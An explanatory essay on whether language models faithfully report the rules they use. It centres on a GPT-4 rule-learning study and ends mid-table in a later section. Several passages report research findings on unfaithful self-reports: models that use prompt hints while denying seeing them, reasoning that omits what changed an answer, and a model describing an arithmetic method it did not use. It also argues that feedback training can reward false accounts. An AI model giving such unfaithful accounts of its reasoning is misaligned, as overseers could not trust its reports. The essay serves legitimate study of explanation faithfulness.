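# Do Language Models Faithfully Report the Rules They Use?

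## What would it take for a model to report its own rule faithfully?

A large language model, the kind of text-producing program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can sort things into groups and state a rule for how it sorts them. Researchers call the stated rule faithful if it is the one the model actually used. The model's own account of how it sorts is the easiest one to get. Its faithfulness matters because people who use a model's verdicts, in fact-checking for instance, want to know how the model reached them before relying on them, as Sun notes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

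Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, gave language models a task that psychologists had already used on people. The model reads descriptions of objects, such as "medium blue rectangle". Each object has one of three sizes, one of three colours and one of three shapes. The objects come in sets of one to five, and a hidden rule, such as "blue", determines which are True and which are False. The prompt shows all the earlier sets with their correct labels, then a new set without labels. An experimenter can then ask the model to label the new objects, to state the rule, or to do both, as Loo and colleagues did with OpenAI's GPT-4.

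A person who applies a rule correctly and states it accurately seems to have the rule in mind and to use it for both tasks. The way engineers build language models doesn't ensure that a model works this way.

Training begins with a stage called pretraining, which uses a huge quantity of text. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside the network, to raise the probability of the token that did come next. If the model gave that token probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* falls towards zero. After pretraining, people judge the model's answers to questions and requests, and further training shifts the weights towards the kind of answer they preferred. This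 tuning with human feedback is why a chatbot replies to a question instead of, say, continuing with a list of similar questions.

The model doesn't learn from either stage that blue objects are True in today's task. It has to learn that from the labelled examples in the prompt, while its weights stay fixed. Researchers call this in-context learning. As the model processes the examples, it computes temporary numbers called activations, which carry information from the examples forward to the point where it produces a word. When a model labels a new case from examples without being asked to state a rule, the label is an implicit prediction.

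The network produces both a label and a stated rule as words that continue a text, but the same part of its computation doesn't necessarily produce both.

### What a rule picks out, and how it is worded

Three sizes, three colours and three shapes make 27 kinds of object. The rule "blue" picks out nine of them, and "neither green nor yellow" picks out the same nine if those are the only other colours. Philosophers call the collection of things a rule picks out its extension, and the way the rule is formulated its intension. Loo and colleagues use both terms and list several pairs of rules that differ only in formulation, such as "not circle" and "triangle or rectangle". No label on any of the 27 kinds could show which rule of such a pair a model was using. A new shape might, since a hexagon fits "not circle" but not "triangle or rectangle". Other pairs, such as "not both blue and round" and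 "either not blue or not round", agree about every object that anyone could add.

Examples narrow down a rule much less than wording does. Suppose the label depends only on an object's own features, and the prompt has shown labels for ten of the 27 kinds of object. The remaining 17 kinds can be labeled in 2¹⁷ (131,072) ways, and each way matches some rule that fits everything in the prompt. Nearly all of these rules are long and absurd, but the examples alone do not rule them out. Saul Kripke's operation "quus", which PhilPapers' *Kripkenstein on Meaning* describes, illustrates a version of this problem in philosophy. Quus gives the same results as plus for numbers below some limit and different results above it, so if a person has only ever added numbers below the limit, their answers fit both operations.

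A model may also not be using a rule at all, in the ordinary sense. A network could give an object three points for being blue, one for being small and one for being a circle, and output "True" at three points or more. Every blue object would score at least three and every other object at most two, so the labels would exactly match those of the rule "blue", even though size and shape also count towards the score. A real network adds up far more contributions, and often no short sentence will describe the total. Loo and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that a model might label objects well by computing "ineffable functions" that involve nothing like logic.

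So "the rule it uses" is a claim about the model, and it needs its own evidence. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, the philosopher Quine (1970) distinguished rules that fit behavior from rules that guide it. He imagined two English grammars that have different rules but allow exactly the same sentences. The boys at one Danish school learn English from one grammar, the boys at another school learn it from the other, and they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit the speech of all the boys because both describe it truly, but each guides only the boys who learned from it, since guiding "is a matter of cause and effect". Comparing stated rules with labels measures fit, whereas faithfulness depends on whether the stated rule guides the model.

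Native speakers have no textbook to point to, and Quine thought that asking them which of two equivalent grammars they follow led round an "oddly warped circle". An investigator who cannot yet say what would make one grammar the speaker's real one does not know what the speaker's answer shows. The same problem arises when an investigator asks a model for its rule, and Loo and colleagues warn that a model could report a different rule from the one it classifies by. Language models offer a way out that Quine did not have for human speakers, because researchers can measure and alter everything that happens inside the network. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) gives this access as a reason to study models rather than people.

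### Plausible, faithful, grounded

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave the now standard definitions of two properties of an explanation. Plausibility is how convincing it is to humans, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025) give an example of a report that is merely plausible in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*. They asked Google's model Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe how it wrote the poem. Gemini described brainstorming, imagery, sound and rhyme, then claimed to have read the poem aloud several times and revised it until it felt right. A human poet might well work like that, but Gemini had no means of reading anything aloud.

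Most unfaithful reports are harder to spot than that one, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judges cannot tell which explanations are faithful. Judges who understood the model well enough to tell would not need the explanation. Checking whether explanations help people make better decisions does not solve the problem either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that "explains" its answers by highlighting random meaningful words in the input when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with the highlights, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

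In the sorting task, a model reports its rule faithfully if, for example, its labels depend on colour alone, blue objects come out True, and it states "blue". A report can also be correct about the task but unfaithful, a possibility that *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) points out for explanations in general. Suppose the hidden rule is "blue", but the model labels each new object by copying the label of the most similar object in the prompt. If it states "blue" when asked for the rule, it has given the true rule, and most of its labels may agree with that rule, but it did not use the rule to produce them. Conversely, a model that sorts by size when it should sort by colour, and states a rule about size, has reported its rule faithfully even though the rule is wrong for the task.

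If a model's labels disagree with its stated rule, that is good evidence that the report is unfaithful, but agreement is much weaker evidence that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that using agreement to measure faithfulness relies on an assumption, seldom stated, that two systems make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Quine's schoolboys are a counterexample to this assumption. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) similarly argues that tests that look only at a model's outputs measure whether those outputs are consistent with one another, rather than whether its explanations are faithful.

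Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation shorter than the process it explains must leave something out, and Jacovi and Goldberg expect that nobody will ever find a strictly faithful explanation. For the network that awards points, the report "blue" names what decides the labels but omits the points for size and shape. That report seems faithful enough for most purposes, though not for predicting what would happen if someone changed the points.

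Even a fully faithful report can be right by luck. Suppose the network does sort by colour, but outputs "blue" because the answer to such puzzles very often depends on colour. It would have output the same word if it had sorted by size. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives an everyday example, in which a model describes itself as "a transformer-based language model" (the transformer is the network design behind nearly all language models). The description is accurate, but the model produces it because it learned the phrase in training, and it need not have examined its own design.

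Such reports lack grounding. A report is grounded if the process it describes caused it. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) requires that changing the property would change the report. Suppose an experimenter alters the activations so that size decides the labels instead of colour, and leaves the prompt unchanged. If the stated rule changes from "blue" to "small" along with the labels, the report is grounded. A report could also be grounded without being faithful, at least in principle. A model that stated "green" whenever blue drove its labels, and "large" whenever small did, would give reports that depend on the process but always misdescribe it. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) reserve "introspection" for self-reports that are both faithful and grounded, which is a sensible definition.

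### Four ways to arrive at a matching rule

Suppose now that a model's stated rule matches its labels almost perfectly. At least four different processes could have brought this about.

One way a model could report its rule faithfully is by inspection. A state in the network makes it label blue objects True, and when asked about the rule, the network uses that same state to compose its answer. Atkinson and colleagues treat a shared immediate cause of this kind as evidence of grounding. If the model works this way, damaging the state should impair both the labels and the report.

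Re-derivation produces the same match without any such link. The labelled examples are still in the prompt when the model has to state a rule, so it can work out afresh what rule they suggest. This is hard to detect because changing the examples changes both the labels and the stated rule, just as it would under inspection. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to change the labelling process while keeping the examples the same. Singh and colleagues raise a related concern about experiments in which a model predicts labels that researchers computed from its own activations. The model can succeed without inspecting those activations if the input alone is enough to predict the labels.

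In a close variant, the model infers a rule from its own earlier answers. If the conversation contains twenty of its labels, it can read them like any other text and find a rule that fits. If something else caused those labels, the rule it reports is a post-hoc rationalisation. Atkinson and colleagues prevented this by asking for choices and self-reports in separate conversations, so that the model had no earlier answers to read.

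In rule-following, the stated rule causes the labels. The model first writes "blue objects are True", which becomes part of the text it is continuing, and then labels the new objects as that sentence requires. The rule is therefore a faithful account of the labels. It resembles a declared intention that is then carried out, and Quine would say that it guides the behaviour as the grammar book guides the schoolboys. But no earlier process caused the statement in the way that grounding requires. We also learn little from it about implicit predictions, since the model may do something quite different when it isn't asked to write a rule first.

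The remaining possibility is that the model guesses from common knowledge. Pretraining text is full of puzzles with their solutions and of people explaining their choices. Lindsey remarks that such examples show a model how to act like an introspective agent, whether or not it is one. A guess will often be right, because models often do what people would expect. To make guessing useless, Atkinson and colleagues trained models to choose on behalf of invented characters, using preferences they had drawn at random. A model might guess that someone buying a washing machine dislikes noise, but it could not use common sense to work out the random numbers behind a character's preferences.

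Of the four, only inspection counts as introspection, in the sense of a report that is both faithful and grounded. Re-derivation and guessing can produce a true report, but it would have been the same if the labels had come from somewhere else. The difference appears in the cases where an honest report would be most useful. Suppose the examples all point to "blue", but a quirk of the network also makes it label every large object True. Re-derivation would give "blue", and a guess probably would too. Only a report that depends on the network's actual process might mention size.

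Comșa and Shanahan require only that a report be accurate and causally linked to the internal state it describes. They count it as introspection when a model rereads text it has just written and infers whether its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words, is high or low. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that a person who reads a thermometer and concludes that she has a fever would then be introspecting too. They require privileged access, meaning that the model can get information about itself more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation. Lindsey likewise excludes any report that a model could have inferred from its own earlier output.

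Some researchers demand more. Lindsey imagines stimulating a network so that it tends to produce the word "love", then asking what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" only because that word is now the most likely. Lindsey would not count this as introspection unless the model had registered the fact about its own state before producing the word. Singh and colleagues require a representation that is *about* another state of the network, and they note that accurate reports can't establish that one exists. A trivial program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity passed a threshold. Its reports would be reliable and have the right cause, but nobody would credit it with self-knowledge. That seems right as a point about the concept of introspection, but someone who only wants to know whether the stated rule produced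 the labels could accept a mechanism as simple as that program if it reported the right rule.

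## What happened when GPT-4 was asked to state its rule and apply it?

Loo and colleagues gave GPT-4 a task that began as an experiment on people. In *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016) told 1,596 online participants that "wudsy" was a word in an alien language and asked them to work out its meaning. Participants saw a set of one to five coloured shapes, judged which were wudsy, and then saw the right answers. If they made any mistakes, they had to wait five seconds. The answers stayed on the screen when the next set appeared, so participants didn't have to remember them. Each concept had 25 sets, or about 75 objects. A computer drew the sets at random, which kept participants from reading the choice of examples as a hint.

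Piantadosi and colleagues wanted to know which logical operations people think with. If the mind has a ready-made operation for "one or the other but not both", then "red or square but not both" should be about as easy to learn as "red or square". If people have to build that operation out of "and", "or" and "not", the first rule should be harder to learn. The researchers could therefore infer the operations from patterns in people's mistakes, without asking them to describe their own thinking.

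After sets 5, 10 and 25, the participants did write down what they took "wudsy" to mean, but Piantadosi and colleagues left these answers out of their analysis because so many were ambiguous. For example, people learning "the unique tallest" and people learning "one of the tallest" both wrote "tallest". The experiment therefore provides no human agreement score to compare with GPT-4's.

### Rules about one object and rules about the whole set

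Loo and colleagues adopted 112 rules from this material (Piantadosi and colleagues counted 108). Of these, 34 need only propositional logic, which combines simple statements such as "it is blue" using words like "and", "or" and "not". Some of the 34 also use "xor" (exclusive or), which means one or the other but not both. A propositional rule depends only on an object's own size, colour and shape, so it always gives a small blue circle the same label.

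The other 78 rules need first-order logic, which adds quantifiers: "there is at least one" (∃) and "for every" (∀). "Same colour as another object" is a rule of this sort. An object *x* in a set *S* is True exactly when

∃*y* in *S* such that *y* ≠ *x* and colour(*y*) = colour(*x*).

Under this rule, a small blue circle is True beside a blue triangle and False beside a green triangle. No combination of "small", "blue" and "circle" can produce both labels, because the circle has all three features in both sets. A long enough list of features might still fit most of the examples that happened to come up.

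Loo and colleagues first had ten models label objects without stating any rule. Over the last quarter of each sequence, when the models had seen most of the evidence, GPT-4 labelled 98.7% of objects correctly under the propositional rules and 73.7% under the first-order rules. People scored 93.2% and 79.2%. Loo and colleagues did not take these scores as proof that GPT-4 had a rule it could state, because people can learn a rule without noticing and then fail to put it into words, and a model might do the same. They therefore ran a second experiment in which GPT-4 had to state its rule.

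### The prompt

GPT-4 had to give a rule and labels in the same answer. A system message (the standing instructions a chat model receives before the conversation starts) told it to learn a "secret rule" that might depend on the colour, size and shape of objects, and on the other objects in each group. GPT-4 had to begin with the words "Based on your examples, I've learned that..." and continue with its best concise description of the rule, without asking for more evidence. The rule had to be consistent with the labels of all the objects so far. GPT-4 then had to list every object in the new group, each followed by an arrow and "True" or "False".

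The user's message then contained the labelled groups, a request for a concise description of the labelling rule "based on these groups of objects", and the new group. Loo and colleagues call GPT-4's answers self-reported rules, but the request was for the rule behind the examples, and the prompt contained no question about how GPT-4 arrives at its own labels.

The researchers repeated the procedure for every group, each time adding the correct labels for the previous group. GPT-4 therefore stated a rule once per group, or 25 times for each hidden rule, for a total of 850 stated rules in the propositional part and 1,950 in the first-order part.

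### Turning sentences into code

To test whether GPT-4's labels matched its stated rules, Loo and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, turn each rule into a draft Python program that takes an object and returns True or False. They then checked and corrected the drafts by hand. They did this for all the propositional rules and for a random 16 of the 78 first-order rules. They also checked the last stated rule for every hidden rule.

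When the hidden rule was "circle and blue", GPT-4's last stated rule was "large and blue". Agreement measures how often a program for "large and blue" gives the same labels as GPT-4 on the new group. Fit to the evidence measures how often the program gives the correct labels on the earlier groups, which here was 85%. A stated rule can be wrong and still have perfect agreement. To do so here, GPT-4 only had to label the large blue objects True and everything else False.

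Recovery requires the last stated rule to be equivalent to the hidden one. In practice, Loo and colleagues counted a rule as recovered if its fit was 100%. This criterion is slightly loose for propositional rules, because random sets like these leave one or two of the 27 kinds of object unseen on average, and a wrong rule could differ from the true one only on those kinds.

### The Bayesian comparison

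Loo and colleagues compared GPT-4 with a Bayesian model of the type that Piantadosi and colleagues had built to predict people's answers. Such a model has a stock of logical operations and a grammar for combining them into rules. Each possible rule *h* starts with a prior probability P(*h*), which is higher for rules that are short in that grammar. After the labelled examples *D*, its probability becomes

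P(*h* | *D*) ∝ P(*D* | *h*) P(*h*),

so rules that explain the labels gain at the expense of rules that do not. To label a new object *x*, the model lets all the rules vote, weighted by their probabilities. Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, give the general form, which for this task is

P(True | *x*, *D*) = Σₕ P(True | *h*, *x*) P(*h* | *D*).

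The Bayesian model doesn't write sentences, so Loo and colleagues treated its most probable rule as the rule it "states". They counted the model's label as True when the vote was above one half.

| | GPT-4, propositional | Bayesian model, propositional | GPT-4, first-order | Bayesian model, first-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 96.3% | 90.2% | 95.5%* | 89.6%* |
| Fit to the evidence | 90.1% | 95.7% | 76.6%* | 88.9%* |
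| Recovery | 44.1% | 82.4% | 0% | 22.7% |
| Correct labels, last quarter | 93.4% | 99.4% | 68.7% | 88.1% |

*From the random sample of 16 first-order rules.

GPT-4 recovered 15 of the 34 propositional rules, while the Bayesian model recovered 28. GPT-4 did better only on agreement. In the propositional part, fewer than 100 of its roughly 2,500 labels departed from the rule it had just stated. It was much worse at following the instruction to fit all the labels so far. On average, its propositional rules contradicted one in ten of those labels, and its first-order rules contradicted nearly one in four.

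GPT-4's lead over the Bayesian model on agreement means less than it seems to. Loo and colleagues attribute the Bayesian model's shortfall to its noise setting, which they describe as the chance that it ignores the rule and labels at a base rate instead. Earlier researchers had set that chance by fitting the model to people's answers. Voting among the rules can also cause mismatches. If the most probable rule has 40% of the probability and favours True, while the rules that share the other 60% favour False, the label will be False, against the "stated" rule. The Bayesian model's agreement is only about 90%, even though its leading rule certainly helps to produce its labels.

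GPT-4 also labelled less accurately when it was asked to state its rule. Its accuracy in the last quarter was 93.4% on propositional rules, down from 98.7% in the first experiment, and 68.7% on first-order rules, down from 73.7%. The agreement figures cover only the labels from the second experiment, because GPT-4 stated no rules in the first.

### What GPT-4's rules looked like

Even when GPT-4 recovered a rule, it often stated it in a longer form than necessary. For "circle or blue" it gave "blue or (yellow or green circle)", which covers the same objects. It had the most trouble with "xor". The hidden rules "circle xor (not blue)" and "not (circle xor blue)" are equivalent because both pick out blue circles and everything that is neither blue nor a circle. GPT-4's final answer for the first was "not (medium blue) and not (large blue)", which fitted 74% of the labels, and for the second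 it was "green or (triangle)", which fitted 53%. The Bayesian model found "blue iff circle" both times, helped by a built-in operation for "if and only if".

The first-order rules gave it more trouble still. These are four of the final rules that Loo and colleagues print:

| Hidden rule | GPT-4's last stated rule | Fit | Bayesian model's most probable rule | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the unique object that is a blue circle | small blue circle | 98% | larger than itself | 97% |
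| larger than a blue object | large and (blue or yellow) | 78% | larger than a blue object | 100% |
| there is a triangle in the set | not (small or blue) or (small (yellow triangle or blue circle)) | 68% | triangle | 57% |
| same colour as another object | large circle or medium triangle or (small circle and (not green)) | 39% | same colour as an object of a different size or shape | 100% |

A high fit means little when nearly all the labels are the same. For the hidden rule "unique blue circle", GPT-4's rule fit 98% of the labels, but the Bayesian model's rule fit 97% by making every object False, since it requires an object to be larger than itself. Nearly all the labels are False because sets with exactly one blue circle are rare. For a similar hidden rule, "unique blue object", GPT-4's rule, "small blue (rectangle or triangle)", fit 82%, worse than the 86% for calling everything False.

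When the correct rule was "larger than a blue object", GPT-4's stated rule reflected a tendency for large objects, which are often bigger than a nearby blue object, while small ones never are. But its rule labels a large yellow triangle True even when the set contains no blue object. It also leaves out medium objects, which should be True when they are beside a small blue one.

Under the rule "there is a triangle in the set", all the objects in a set share one label. GPT-4's rule instead labels objects by size, colour and shape. The Bayesian model did no better. Its rule was "triangle", which marks the triangles True but fails to mark the other objects in their sets True.

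The last row is the clearest example of GPT-4 stringing features together. Its rule doesn't mention a second object. Loo and colleagues suggest that in such cases GPT-4 was collecting features of objects labeled True. The rule fits 39% of the labels, so the opposite rule would have fit 61%.

None of GPT-4's final rules used a quantifier, although the system message had told it that other objects in the group might matter. In 4.4% of the sampled cases, it stated a rule along the way that needed a quantifier, but that rule was never correct. When the correct rule was "exactly one blue object in the set", it at one point gave "unique size in group", which matched 56% of the labels. Another of these attempts was "shape and color have been previously labeled true", which amounts to looking up the labels of earlier objects. Loo and colleagues think that listing quantifier words in the prompt might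 have led GPT-4 to use them more, but they did not test this.

They also wonder whether people do something similar. Someone who scores well on a first-order rule may be using a mix of simple features, and may never consider a rule as odd as "same color as all other objects of the same shape". They could not check this because they had no usable descriptions from the human participants.

### The argument for a common representation

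Loo and colleagues start by conceding that a stated rule may have no connection to whatever produced the labels. They cite earlier work in which experimenters steered models towards certain answers and the models wrote plausible justifications for them.

They find it "unsurprising" that GPT-4, given its pretraining and tuning, offers *some* rule that combines sizes, colours and shapes with words like "and" and "or".

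A rule can be on topic without matching the labels that follow it or explaining the earlier examples. Loo and colleagues say training did not guarantee that GPT-4's rules would do either, but the rules agreed closely with its labels and, in the propositional part, explained most of the evidence. They conclude that "the most parsimonious interpretation" of the high agreement is a common representation, meaning that one internal state drives both the stated rule and the labels.

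A common representation would explain the agreement more simply than the alternatives would. This is an inference to the best explanation, not a proof, so its strength depends on what the alternatives are.

GPT-4's labels and stated rule seem to have been connected, and the first-order results give this some support that Loo and colleagues do not spell out. On the first-order rules, the share of correct labels fell by about 25 percentage points and the stated rule was often wrong too, yet agreement between the two only fell from 96.3% to 95.5%. If GPT-4 had worked out the rule and the labels separately, agreement should have fallen further, because two separate attempts would not usually go wrong on the same objects. These figures cannot show how the two were connected.

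Loo and colleagues state their conclusion more strongly in some places than in others. When they define agreement, they call it evidence that GPT-4 uses its stated rule to classify, "or more precisely" that the rule and the labels share a representation. In the general discussion, they write that the agreement suggests GPT-4 "actually applied" these rules to new objects. That is a stronger claim than a shared representation, because a single state might produce both the rule and the labels and still work quite differently from the English sentence. They acknowledge part of this difficulty, since they cannot tell whether the "or" in a rule such as "large or blue" is the "or" of logic or something close to it that behaves differently in some cases. They suggest that the best evidence would come from examining the representations inside a network, which they could not do with GPT-4 because it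 is a closed model.

### The experiments on Gemma

The last two experiments in the study used Gemma 7B, a much smaller Google model whose weights are public. Loo and colleagues never asked it to state a rule. They trained it further on people's answers, so that its probability of "True" for an object moved towards the share of participants who had called that object wudsy. On new sequences of objects, its probabilities accounted for 84.8% of the variation in people's answers, significantly more than the Bayesian model's did. A second copy, trained on the correct labels instead, labelled objects more accurately but accounted for only 57.6% of the variation, so accuracy alone doesn't explain how closely the first copy matched people.

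The match also held for 20 rules left out of training. But it nearly disappeared for two rules about having the majority or minority colour in a set, an idea that is not in any of the original 112 rules.

Loo and colleagues treat these results as converging evidence that language models form hypotheses much as people do. That may be right, but it bears only indirectly on GPT-4's stated rules. Jake Russin, a postdoctoral researcher in Pavlick's group who took no part in the study, pointed out in The Brown Daily Herald's *LLM reasoning has striking similarities with human cognition, Brown researchers find* (2026) that training models to predict human language rewards them for mimicking human thinking. When their behaviour looks human, it is therefore hard to know whether they share principles with people or have learned to imitate them.

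Lake and colleagues have since improved on the Bayesian model's predictions by training a small network to imitate a Bayesian model and then tuning it on people's answers. They scored each model by adding up the log probabilities it gave to answers it had not trained on, so a total closer to zero is better. On the logical concepts from Piantadosi and colleagues, the tuned network scored about −69,400 and the Bayesian model about −79,000. The Bayesian model's short rules may therefore not match the rules people have in mind, and GPT-4's longer rules may be no less like people's.

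### A result from April 2024

Loo and colleagues released the study in July 2025, and it later appeared in volume 146 of the *Journal of Memory and Language*. The Debrief's *Large Language Models Rival Humans in Learning Logical Rules, New Study Finds* reported that the journal had accepted it for February 2026. The Debrief called the 96.3% agreement "a strong sign" of a shared representation, which is firmer than the study's own wording.

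Loo and colleagues collected their data in April 2024 from gpt-4-1106-preview, a version of GPT-4. In March 2025 they tested the same endpoint again (the address at which OpenAI serves that version) and could not reproduce its earlier rule-learning performance. In the last quarter of the task, its accuracy on propositional rules was again 98.7%, but its accuracy on first-order rules fell from 73.7% to 69.3%. They think OpenAI had probably changed the model in the meantime.

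The prompt may also have contributed to the difference in scores. The later version of GPT-4 refused more often when evidence was thin, so the researchers rewrote the instructions to encourage guessing. The instructions they print for March 2025 ask for a best guess at the rule before the labels, but they compare the results with April figures from the experiment without stated rules. The March scores are no worse than those from the April run that did ask for rules, at 98.7% against 93.4% on propositional rules and 69.3% against 68.7% on first-order rules. The researchers published no new agreement figure, so the 96.3% applies only to one version of GPT-4 at one time.

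A follow-up from Brown University, *Compositional Representations of Logic in Large Language Models* (2025), repeated the rule-stating experiment on models with public weights. Two of Meta's Llama models, with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, outperformed GPT-4. Smaller models did poorly when they had to both state a rule and label objects, though they labelled well when that was their only task. The comparison with GPT-4 is loose because ChatGPT graded the new models' answers and the follow-up measured the correctness of their stated rules differently.

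## Why would training alone lead a model to state a plausible rule?

Loo and colleagues accept that training explains why GPT-4 stated some rule of the right kind, but they say it doesn't explain why its rules agreed so closely with its labels. The amount left for a common representation to explain depends on what each stage of training rewards.

### What pretraining rewards

Suppose a training text contains a passage *x* followed by a continuation *y*, which consists of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ. The model's log probability for the whole continuation is

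log p(*y* | *x*) = Σₜ log p(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁),

and pretraining adjusts the weights to raise this sum. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give an objective of the same form for supervised fine-tuning, a later step in which developers train a model on example answers.

GPT-4 had to begin its answer with "Based on your examples, I've learned that". When people write something like this after a list of examples, a rule about the examples usually comes next. If the next word in such a text is "blue", a model that gives "blue" a probability of 0.2 incurs a training penalty of about 1.6, and one that gives it 0.001 incurs a penalty of about 6.9. Training on many puzzles and their solutions therefore raises the probability of the words that solutions tend to contain, such as the names of the puzzle's features and the words "and", "or" and "not".

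The people who wrote those solutions had sorted things the way people do. The model learns to predict what they wrote, and the training penalty doesn't depend on how the model itself would sort the objects. Loo and colleagues cite earlier work on the same task, which found that the expectations a language model learns from general text are a good guide to the hypotheses people form. We should therefore expect GPT-4 to state a human-sounding rule even if it sorts objects in a way that no human does.

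Pretraining may also account for some of the agreement. Someone who writes that the blue objects are True will usually then mark the blue objects True, so a model that predicts such text well should tend to write labels that follow from a rule already stated. This tendency could have affected GPT-4's labels, since it stated its rule first. We can't tell from the pretraining objective alone how strong the tendency will be in a given model.

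### What human feedback rewards

In the next stage, a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a separate network, the reward model, which gives each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a score r(*x*, *y*). If the rater preferred answer *y*⁺ to answer *y*⁻, the standard loss for that pair is

−log σ(r(*x*, *y*⁺) − r(*x*, *y*⁻)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

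The function σ turns the difference between two scores into a predicted probability that a rater will prefer the first answer. Equal scores give 50%. If three raters in four prefer the first answer, the average loss is lowest when its score is log 3 (about 1.1) higher than the second answer's.

The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. Pres and colleagues write the quantity to maximise as

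Σₓ E[r(*x*, *ŷ*)],

where *ŷ* is an answer that the model itself produces to the prompt *x*. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the pretrained model, but that penalty depends only on the probabilities the two models give to text.

The score r(*x*, *y*) depends only on the prompt and the answer. Two models could label the same objects identically, one by sorting them by colour and the other by copying the label of the most similar example. If both then answer the same prompt with "I labelled the blue objects True," they receive the same score, although only the first model's answer accurately describes how it chose the labels.

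A false account can even receive a higher reward than a true one. Suppose the second model could also write, accurately, "I compared each object with the earlier ones and copied the closest label." If three in four raters preferred the crisp sentence about blue objects, its reward would be about 1.1 higher, and training would make the model more likely to write it.

Raters can catch some false accounts. If an answer states the rule "blue" and then labels a blue circle False, a careful rater will mark it down. GPT-4 gave its rule and its labels in a single answer, so this kind of feedback could have rewarded agreement between them, regardless of what produced it. If the rule and the labels appeared in separate conversations, the feedback could not reward agreement, because neither answer would look wrong alone. Pres and colleagues argue that many failures of language models are hard or impossible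 to detect because developers score each answer separately.

Given the two stages together, we would expect a model to state some rule, use the right vocabulary and sound confident. We would also have some reason to expect its labels to match a rule it has just stated. We can't tell from these stages how closely the labels will match, whether the rule will fit the earlier examples, or whether the rule is related to how the model sorts when nobody asks for one.

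### Convincing explanations that were false

In an early study, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues examined chain-of-thought reasoning, which a model writes step by step before its answer. They added text to the prompt that suggested a particular answer. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), this shifted the models' answers significantly, but their written reasoning never mentioned the suggestion. Later work found the same problem in models trained specifically to reason at length. Some of these models used a hint in a question to answer it but denied seeing any hint.

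A single word can have a similar effect. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, gave Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct a sentence about an older man sweeping the ground while someone else enters a building, and asked whether it follows that the man is outdoors. The model assigned 99.8% probability to "neutral", meaning that the sentence doesn't settle the matter, and explained that the man might be sweeping inside a building. The researchers then changed "the building" to "the greyish building" and asked again in a fresh conversation. The model now assigned 93.8% to "entailment", meaning that the man must be outdoors, and explained that sweeping the ground implies as much. Each explanation is plausible on its own. But both versions mention the sweeping, so it can't be what changed the answer, and the second explanation doesn't mention "greyish".

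Tests like these show that an explanation has left out a cause, but not what the model did instead. Anthropic's researchers looked for that in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku by tracing the computation inside the network as it added 36 and 59. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes two parallel paths, one that estimates the sum and one that works out its last digit exactly. The first gives something in the low nineties, the second gives a number ending in 5, and together they produce 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

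Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without any such guidance. We would expect this if pretraining rewards both predicting human statements and getting sums right, without requiring the model's explanations to match its method.

The example also shows that a model's answers can match its stated method even when it doesn't use that method. The school method gives 95 for 36 + 59, as the model does, and the two will agree on every other sum the model gets right. Comparing answers on those sums therefore wouldn't reveal that the report is false. However, Anthropic says that its tools capture only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what they show may be an artefact of the tools. For the model's account to be true, the tracing would have to have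 missed a large carrying mechanism, which it doesn't strictly rule out.

### Does a convincing explanation help people predict the model?

If convincing explanations are usually accurate, a rater who rewards them might still be rewarding accuracy. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* by asking whether people could use a model's explanation of one answer to predict its other answers.

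In one example, GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a BLT, a sandwich containing bacon, in Casablanca. It explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said the opposite. The explanation was factually correct and made sense, but it gave readers the wrong idea of how GPT-4 would behave.

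Chen and colleagues measured how often this happens with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two tasks. One, StrategyQA, consists of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. In the other, the model picks the better of two replies to a post. The models sometimes wrote their explanations before answering and sometimes after. The researchers had language models write related questions for each explanation, ten for StrategyQA and six for the reply task. On StrategyQA, three people who had passed a qualifying exam judged what answer the explanation implied for each related question. GPT-4 made these judgments on the reply task, after the researchers checked that it agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another.

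The main measure, precision, is the share of usable questions on which the model gave the answer that the explanation implied:

precision = (1/|*C*|) Σ 1[implied answer to *x*′ = model's answer to *x*′],

where the sum runs over the set *C* of related questions *x*′ for which the explanation implies some answer, and 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not.

| | GPT-3.5, explanation first | GPT-3.5, answer first | GPT-4, explanation first | GPT-4, answer first |
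|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | 77.3% | 76.8% | 81.1% | 83.9% |
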